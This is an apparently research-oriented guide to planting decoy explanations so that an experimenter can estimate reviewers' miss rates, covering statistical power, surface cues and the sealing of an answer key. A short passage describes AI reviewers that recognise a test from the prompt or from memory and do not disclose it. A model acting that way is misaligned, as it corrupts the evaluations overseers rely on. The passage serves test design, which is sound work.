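A small pilot can't show that reviewers miss decoys and genuine errors at the same rate. Suppose they miss 16 of 40 genuine errors and 12 of 40 decoys. The difference of 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 31, so the decoys could still be far easier to catch than genuine errors.

To show a match, the experimenter has to choose the largest acceptable difference, δ, and test whether the real difference is smaller. The usual test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. If both miss rates are really p, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately

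n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of declaring a match when the rates differ by δ or more, and an 80% chance of declaring one when the rates are equal. For p = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, n is about 410.

The last column of this table shows how much the choice of δ affects the estimated number of missed errors. It gives the estimates for a case where reviewers rejected 60 genuine errors and missed 40, and the miss rate on decoys is too low or too high by the full δ.

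| Largest acceptable difference | Judgements per group | Estimated number missed (truth: 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,640 | 32 to 49 |
| 10 points | 410 | 26 to 60 |
| 15 points | 180 | 20 to 73 |
| 20 points | 100 | 15 to 90 |

These numbers are for one comparison, so testing three types separately takes three times as many judgements. They also apply only if the two true rates are exactly equal. If the true rates differ by 3 points, confirming that the difference is below 10 points takes about 610 judgements per group.

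Judgements by the same reviewer tend to be similar, which raises the required number further. If each reviewer makes k judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 410 becomes about 800. This applies when different reviewers judge the decoys and the genuine errors. If every reviewer judges equal numbers of both, differences in strictness largely cancel out.

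Judgements of the same explanation are also correlated, and the effect doesn't cancel out because the two groups contain different explanations. If ten reviewers judge each explanation and the correlation is 0.2, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 2.8, to about 1,150 per group, covering 115 explanations. Using 410 different genuine errors, each judged once, would avoid the problem, but if explainer faults affect 5–9% of features, finding that many would require auditing roughly 4,600 to 8,200 explanations. Most experimenters will therefore have to accept a wide margin and should report the confidence interval for the difference instead of claiming a match.

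### Hardware bugs and tampered code

Nobody seems to have compared miss rates on decoy and genuine explanations, so the evidence on difficulty comes from other fields. Two studies of code suggest opposite conclusions.

Mahmud compared two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a real bug and one with a planted bug. The real bugs were mistakes made by code-writing models, and the planted ones were single changes to a correct design, such as a swapped operator. Twelve language models reviewed every version. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%), so an estimate based on planted bugs would have been about a third of the true miss rate. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible token, while a real one sits in plausible-looking code written by a model.

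Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed planted ones. The paper's significance test (p < 0.001) also treats all 504 pairs of judgements as independent, although they concern only 42 designs.

Reweighting the kinds of planted bugs wouldn't have raised their miss rate to the 5.6% for real bugs. In a slightly larger set of 50 planted bugs, the miss rate was 5.0% for the hardest kind, swapping the two branches of a conditional expression, and between 0% and 4.2% for the five other kinds. With so few misses, though, the difference between 5.0% and 5.6% could be due to chance.

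An older OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from "tampering", in which paid contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could run a critic model on their edited answers, and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

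The researchers compared the inserted bugs with bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers during ordinary rating work. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. The way each set was collected probably explains why the two studies disagree:

| Set of bugs | Who made them | How they were selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, real | Code-writing models | Failed a simulation test | Missed more often |
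| Hardware, planted | Software making one change | Failed a simulation test | Missed less often |
| ChatGPT, detected | ChatGPT | A person had noticed them | Easier and less severe |
| ChatGPT, inserted | Contractors | Had to get past a critic | Harder and more severe |

In the hardware study, a bug was included in either set if it failed a test, whether or not a reviewer could see it. In the OpenAI study, the set of detected bugs excluded any that people had overlooked, and the critic check removed many easy bugs from the inserted set. Such a check can have a large effect. Suppose half of the candidate bugs are easy and a critic misses them 5% of the time, while the other half are hard and it misses them 50% of the time. The average miss rate is 27.5%. Keeping only the bugs that the critic misses at least once in three attempts retains 14% of the easy ones and 88% of the hard ones, which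 raises the average miss rate to 44%.

McAleese and colleagues also found signs of undetected genuine errors when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because CriticGPT had selected the first group of answers, but they suggest that a collection of detected errors can leave out many others.

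To check that the inserted bugs weren't trivially detectable, the researchers trained discriminators, which are models that predict whether code has been tampered with. Small discriminators performed poorly, and performance improved steadily with size, which suggests the bugs had few obvious giveaways. But a discriminator's score is a poor measure of how hard a bug is to find. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. The discriminators also compared tampered code with good code, so this test didn't measure whether inserted bugs resembled genuine ones. The researchers describe the distributions of inserted and genuine bugs as "quite different".

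### When the genuine errors are mislabelled

Decoys can seem too easy because some of the supposed genuine errors aren't errors. In the hardware study, 6 of the 120 designs originally labelled faulty were functionally correct and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks, such as an artificial delay. These six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses across all twelve models and raised the pooled miss rate from 4.3% to 8.2%. Three of them also made one group of bugs look hard to detect. Most models appeared to miss 30–50% of that group, and all of those misses came from these three designs.

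The same problem probably distorts a much larger difference in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five language models as code reviewers on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from public projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones. The researchers also counted every piece of code that a fix removed or changed as a bug location, although the fixes included reformatting and other unrelated changes. Haiku scored 0.364 on another collection of 50 real changes, in which people had listed 136 problems by hand. The projects and the judge were different too, but the labels may well explain much of the drop to 0.066.

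A reference set of genuine errors has the same weakness, because auditors can include correct explanations by mistake. Before making decoys harder, the experimenter should recheck the supposed errors that nearly every reviewer accepted.

### When planted and real faults differ in kind

Decoys with the wrong types of error may still rank reviewers correctly. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested this with AI agents that trace a problem in a data pipeline, such as a wrong revenue figure, to its source. It compared planted faults, such as renamed columns or duplicated records, with real incidents, almost all of which were queries that didn't do what the user intended.

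They measured the overlap in types with the total variation distance, ½ Σ |g_t − d_t|, which is 0 if two sets have the same mix of types and 1 if they share no types. In the first comparison, the distance was 1. The table gives the share of faults each model traced correctly in two separate comparisons of three models.

| Comparison | Model | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
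| First | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| Second | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The ranking was the same for planted and real faults in both comparisons. This is weak evidence, since two random rankings of three models agree one time in six, and Kwok and colleagues note that their samples were small. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the order of the five models changed. Minimax M2.7 was second on planted bugs and last on real ones, while GPT-5.4 mini was last on planted bugs and third on real ones. The rank correlation was only 0.3, but the problems with the real set make this result hard to interpret too.

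Neither study supports using planted errors of the wrong type to estimate absolute miss rates. In the second comparison, real faults were 29 points easier than planted ones for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 points harder for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so no single correction would have worked for both. A decoy pilot with one group of reviewers, or one model, therefore can't supply a correction for another.

### Why the right types can still be too easy

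Planted and genuine errors may not be equally difficult, even when they match closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small language models to notice their own mistakes in multiplication and sudoku. They trained each model on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error.

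The researchers designed the planted errors after studying the mistakes that such models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check the match in multiplication, they took 100 real mistakes from each model and, for each mistake, generated 10,000 planted errors at the step where it occurred. The planted errors included the model's exact mistake in 95–99% of cases.

The training still raised accuracy in multiplication by less than five points. The models had mostly learned to recognise the planted errors. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors, but only 20% of the mistakes made by a copy of itself trained only on correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math, recognition fell from 100% to 78%, and the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. The largest drop, from 94% to 8%, was for Qwen in sudoku, but the researchers didn't measure how closely the planted errors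 matched genuine ones there.

These gaps are larger than an ordinary reviewer would show, because the models had practised on the planted errors. But the explanation Wu and colleagues propose, that a model's own mistakes depend on the context and occur where the wrong step seems right to it, could apply to decoys too. Their measure of the match was whether the planted errors included a particular mistake at a particular step, not whether they tended to occur at the steps where the model goes wrong. The researchers placed the errors at random steps, although they report that more complex placement schemes didn't help.

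An explainer is probably also more likely to make mistakes on some features than on others. It may have called a feature for "Hates" "third-person singular verbs" because film titles gave it little reason to suspect that the feature was for a single word. If an experimenter makes the same substitution for a feature that is active on "runs" in cooking instructions, the decoy is the right type of mistake, but a reviewer may find it much easier to reject. It is therefore better to choose features for decoys that resemble the ones the explainer gets wrong, for example in how often they are active, how varied their examples are and how many elements their true explanations have. Decoys may resemble genuine mistakes even more closely if an explainer produces them from poor evidence.

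Matching decoys to genuine errors by type ensures that they contain the kinds of error reviewers will face, in proportions that the experimenter can correct. Decoys of a given type may still be easier or harder to spot than genuine errors of that type, which only a pilot with both can show. Matching by type also doesn't make decoys safe to use as practice. CriticGPT learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, even though they occurred in ChatGPT's real answers. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a similar risk for fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by running software on many generated inputs. Developers can tune fuzzers to planted bugs without making them better at finding real ones, so evaluations usually report results on real programs as well. Reviewers who get feedback on decoys might likewise get better at spotting decoys but not genuine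 errors, and only a fresh sample of genuine errors would reveal this.

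## Removing surface cues

Reviewers can recognise even a well-matched decoy from its wording or presentation. These cues lower the miss rate for decoys but don't help reviewers find genuine errors, so the decoy miss rate can't be used to estimate how many genuine errors they missed.

### Where the cues come from

Different ways of making decoys tend to leave different cues. The links in this table are mostly inferred from how the methods work, not measured.

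| Cue | Methods that tend to cause it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Editing, since dropping a context shortens the sentence | Match the lengths of genuine errors of the same type |
| Hedging | Writer models, and explainers given poor evidence | Match the share of genuine errors that contain a hedge |
| Specificity | Edits that narrow the trigger, and swaps that survive a falsity check | Choose edits and swaps that are as specific as genuine errors |
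| Vocabulary | Writer models that repeat words from their prompt | Vary the worked examples and check for words found mainly in decoys |
| A writer's habits | Writer models | Use several writers, then reword every item with one model |
| Formatting | Editing by hand | Run one script over every item to standardise capitals, quotation marks and full stops |
| Missing scores or metadata | All methods | Score decoys in the usual pipeline and take other metadata from genuine items |
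| Place in the queue | All methods, if someone adds the decoys in a batch | Shuffle the whole queue |

For most metadata, the simplest solution is to put the decoy in the database record of the explanation it replaces, so that it keeps the same date, identifier and explainer name. The old score belongs to the replaced explanation, so the experimenter has to compute a new one for the decoy. If genuine errors have an average detection score of 0.8 and the decoys average 0.6, reviewers can use the score as a cue. To prevent this, the experimenter can keep only decoys whose scores fall in the same range as those of genuine errors, or hide all scores if too few decoys remain.

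Position alone can reveal the answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. In one of them, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures, and the labels for the rest follow a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. A queue with all the decoys at the end would have the same flaw.

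### What decoys should resemble

Decoys should read like genuine errors, even if those errors don't read like correct explanations. An explainer that can't find the pattern may write something vague, such as "technical terms and phrases", and an experienced reviewer may be right to distrust it.

Suppose 60% of genuine errors are vague but only 20% of correct explanations are, and reviewers miss 20% of vague errors and 60% of precise ones. Out of 100 genuine errors, reviewers will reject 64 and miss 36. If the experimenter makes the decoys as precise as the correct explanations, reviewers will miss 52% of the decoys. The experimenter will then apply that rate to the 64 rejected errors and estimate that reviewers missed 69.

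Swapped explanations are worded like correct explanations because they are correct explanations of other features. Swapping in pairs prevents reviewers from using the wording to separate decoys from true controls, but it also removes any help the wording would give them in ordinary work. It isn't clear how much this matters, since genuine errors may not be vaguer than correct explanations on average. The experimenter can settle this by comparing the wording of errors in the reference set with that of verified correct explanations.

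A test for surface cues should compare decoys with genuine errors. A test that compares them with correct explanations, like the comparison with good code in the CriticGPT study, could reject ideal decoys because they read like errors.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best evidence on how much text alone can reveal comes from natural language inference, a test of language understanding. Each item pairs a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", with a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". A system must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. Researchers can check whether it does by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

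Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran such a check on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for which crowd workers had been asked to write hypotheses of each kind. The classifier was right on 67% of SNLI items and about 53% of MultiNLI items, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right about 35% of the time.

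The classifier succeeded because the workers had taken shortcuts. They often wrote true hypotheses by removing detail, possible ones by adding a purpose or an adjective, and false ones by using a negative or an incompatible activity such as sleeping. Possible hypotheses in SNLI also tended to be longer, with a median of 9 tokens, while 60% of the true ones had 7 or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis, and "outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of one. The worked examples in a decoy writer's prompt could have the same effect.

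These cues made the task easier than it appeared. One inference system correctly labeled 86.5% of SNLI test items, but only 72.7% of the ones that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024) report in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* that language models leave even stronger cues than people do. They gave the SNLI workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and trained a classifier on each model's hypotheses alone. The classifiers were right 86–96% of the time, compared with 72% for a similar classifier on hypotheses written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's false hypotheses, and many other give-away words came from the prompt. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses was also right on 68–81% of another's, so using several models wouldn't remove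 the habits they share. These models are old, and newer ones may write more varied text.

The two studies show that when people and models are asked to write a particular kind of sentence, the result is often recognisable. A decoy writer is also asked for a particular kind of text, a plausible wrong explanation, while an explainer that makes a genuine error is trying to write a correct one. Both studies compared true sentences with false ones, though, so they don't show how much decoys would differ from genuine errors.

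### A classifier for decoys

The main test for surface cues is to train a classifier to separate decoys from genuine errors using the text, formatting, metadata and queue position, which is everything the reviewer sees except the evidence. The decoys should have the same mix of error types as the reference set. Otherwise the classifier might succeed only because some error types, such as narrow explanations, are more common among the decoys, which reweighting can already correct. All items about the same feature should be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

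The result is a balanced accuracy on the held-out items. Let A be the set of items that a rule labels as planted, P_D(A) the share of decoys in A, and P_G(A) the share of genuine errors in A. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ [P_D(A) + (1 − P_G(A))] = ½ [1 + P_D(A) − P_G(A)]

The total variation distance (TV) between decoys and genuine errors is the largest value that |P_D(A) − P_G(A)| can take for any set A. No rule can therefore exceed

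½ (1 + TV)

Chen proves the same bound for rules that read only the marked positions in fuzzing items. The best rule labels an item as planted when its text and presentation are more common among decoys than among genuine errors.

Rearranging the bound gives TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies a TV distance of at least 0.30. A reviewer who followed the classifier's rule, without reading any evidence, would reject decoys 30 percentage points more often than genuine errors, and the miss rates would differ by the same amount.

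The implied distance is an estimate because the balanced accuracy comes from a sample. With 100 decoys and 100 genuine errors in the test set, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.72, so the data are compatible with a distance as low as 0.17.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that when the two sets don't differ, the classifier's accuracy on n test items is approximately normal, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). For 200 items the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy below about 0.57 (1.96 standard deviations above ½) can't be distinguished from chance. A test of this size can miss real differences. By the paper's formula for statistical power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.60 would exceed 0.57 about 81% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 0.55 would do so only 29% of the time.

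Few experimenters will have 100 confirmed errors for testing and more for training. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) warns that tests of this kind are unsuitable for small datasets because they can't use the whole sample to compute the result. Cross-validation partly solves this. The experimenter divides the items into ten parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. They then repeat the whole procedure many times with the labels "decoy" and "genuine" shuffled to find out what chance would produce.

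If the classifier succeeds, its most heavily weighted inputs and most confident predictions usually reveal the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures for misleading patterns planted in training data, and the same arithmetic helps rank suspicious words here. Coverage is the share of all items that contain the word, and productivity is the largest share of those items that belong to one class. If "various" appears in 27 of 100 decoys and 3 of 100 genuine errors, its coverage is 15% and its productivity is 90%. A rule that labels only the items containing this word as decoys has a balanced accuracy of 0.62.

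### Why passing the test isn't proof

A classifier can miss a cue because it had too little data or because it wasn't given the input that contains the cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates the second problem with an altered version of SNLI. Each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis contains another, and only the pair determines the answer. A classifier that reads both sentences can solve this dataset perfectly without understanding either, but a hypothesis-only classifier can't use the codes.

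They found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise as well raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The classifier then solved 15% of the items that had seemed free of cues, although a single noun from the premise should rarely be enough to judge a hypothesis.

A model that writes decoys after seeing the activating examples might borrow words from the first example more often than the explainer does. A classifier that reads only the explanation would miss this cue, so it is worth training another that also receives simple facts about the examples, such as how many words they share with the explanation. This second classifier shouldn't read the examples in full, because it might then detect decoys by judging whether the explanation fits the examples, which is the reviewer's job.

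A classifier may detect decoys from a cue that reviewers don't use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether a judge follows a cue by changing the cue in an item while leaving the error alone, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. An experimenter could test decoys the same way by showing half of the reviewers a decoy with a hedge and the other half the same decoy without it. If the miss rates are similar, removing the hedge is less urgent.

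### Projected threats in airport screening

For years, airports have planted false targets using threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' belongings. They use the share that a screener detects to identify staff who need more training. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from one European airport.

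The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained a visible artefact, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle among neatly packed items. They rated 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it, and 34% had at least one of the two faults. This share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Screeners rarely complained about a threat's colour, size or edges, and seldom agreed with each other when they did. Most of the faults came from where the software had put the threat. Similarly, a decoy could be a natural sentence but a strange explanation for that particular feature.

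Screeners at this airport normally detected 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that this rate probably overstates detection of real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rates useful for comparing screeners, since those who detect more projected threats also do better on a certification test. Anyone copying the study would face two limitations, which are that raters could report only artefacts they consciously noticed and that they rarely see real threats, so they may not know how one should look.

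### Asking reviewers to guess

A human test of decoys can use genuine errors from the reference set to make up for a lack of real examples. After the review, the experimenter shows reviewers equal numbers of decoys and genuine errors, without the evidence, and asks which ones were planted and why. Reviewers should know that every explanation is false. If some were correct, a reviewer could do well by labelling the false ones as planted, and the test would measure reviewing skill instead of the decoys' realism.

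They can then repeat the exercise with the activating examples visible, which may reveal decoys that fit their features poorly. It is best to ask for a general impression before asking about particular cues. In the airport study, screeners said 14% of images looked artificial in general, but found artefacts in 24% when they rated placement and alignment separately.

The 0.57 threshold applies only to independent guesses, and guesses by the same person aren't independent, so the experimenter should compare averages across reviewers. The reasons reviewers give for their guesses are often more useful than the score. If several reviewers write that the planted explanations "avoid the obvious word", the experimenter knows what to fix. Reviewers who have taken this test shouldn't review similar decoys again.

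The human test can't replace the classifier, because some cues are visible only across many items. Idahl and colleagues give an example with film reviews labelled as positive or negative. An earlier study had inserted "text" into positive reviews and "video" into negative ones, which left ungrammatical sentences that people would soon notice. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review that contained "movie". Each remaining review read naturally, but every review containing "movie" was now positive. A model trained on these reviews correctly classified only 47.5% of the original test reviews that contained "movie".

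### Model reviewers that recognise a test

An AI reviewer may recognise decoys for reasons that people wouldn't. It may have seen them in its training data, or it may infer from the prompt or from an unusual run of explanations that it is being tested. Asking the model whether it noticed anything is not enough, since Claude never mentioned recognising the famous GPT-2 circuit even though it could describe the circuit from memory.

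A better check is to run the model with its usual instructions but without any activating examples or other evidence. It should then reject decoys and genuine errors at similar rates. If it rejects 50% of the decoys and 20% of the genuine errors, it must be using the wording, the presentation or its memory. Even if the rates match, the model could still recognize decoys when it sees the evidence, for example by remembering the feature's examples. To limit the role of memory, experimenters should keep decoys out of public datasets and make new ones for each new model.

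### Rewriting, matching and their risks

Having one model rewrite every item can remove differences in style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing changes the style of a text much more than its content, and that language models shift the text towards their own style. But in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier could still identify which model had written a text after another model had paraphrased or translated it, with accuracy close to that on the originals. Rewriting therefore probably leaves differences in what a writer mentions, such as naming two domains where the explainer names one.

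Keeping explanations short does not reliably hide these differences. The hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's study averaged about nine tokens, and classifiers still found strong cues in them. Some of the differences may not show in explanations, however, because *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) studied texts of 300 to 500 words and cautions that shorter ones may contain too little signal.

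Rewriting can also change the error. "January and February in legal documents" might become "dates at the start of the year in legal documents", which is a different claim. A rewriter that can see the activating examples might correct the mistake, for instance by adding "in contracts" to "names of months". The rewriter should therefore see only the explanation and an instruction to keep every claim. A person or another model should then compare the two versions, and the final wording has to pass the falsity check. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, paraphrasing changed simulation and detection scores little, so a large change in scores on the same passages suggests that the claim has changed.

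Rewriting can also change genuine errors. If the rewriter turns "various technical terms" into "technical terms", it removes vagueness that reviewers would see in ordinary work. The experimenter should check whether genuine errors and correct explanations still differ as much after rewriting as before. Using the explainer as the rewriter should help keep the text close to what reviewers normally read. If the decoys already pass the classifier test, it is safer not to rewrite anything.

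Matching avoids these risks but can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every false hypothesis that contains "no" makes the word a sign that a hypothesis isn't false, because it then appears mostly in the other two classes. Similarly, if an experimenter deletes every decoy that contains "possibly", a reviewer could learn that any explanation with this word is genuine. The solution is to make the word equally common in decoys and genuine errors. To balance length, the experimenter can pair each genuine error with a decoy of the same type that is within a word or two of its length.

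After each repair, the experimenter should train a new classifier, because removing one cue may strengthen another. The final test should use a different kind of classifier and new items. Feng and colleagues describe SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose creators had selected answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. A stronger model that read the full questions solved it easily.

### The sealed key

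Decoys are deliberately false entries in a record that other people may rely on, so the experimenter needs a complete list of them. For each decoy, the list should contain the identifier, the planted text, the original explanation, the type of error and the location of every copy. Someone who isn't reviewing should keep the list outside the reviewing software, because a hidden field called "decoy" would be a cue for any model reviewer with access to the database.

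The key should be sealed before the review begins. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash of the key file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Anyone can later check the opened file against the hash, so nobody can remove an inconvenient decoy unnoticed after seeing the results. The file should include a long random string so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about its contents.

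When the review ends, the keyholder opens the file and withdraws every decoy, whether or not reviewers caught it. The keyholder restores the original explanations, corrects any exported copies and searches for the planted sentences to confirm that none remain. Nobody should publish the reviewed explanations or use them as training data until this is done. If other people use the database continuously, the experimenter should plant decoys only in a separate copy. The decoys that reviewers accepted are the most dangerous ones to leave behind, because the record would show them as checked and approved even though they are false.
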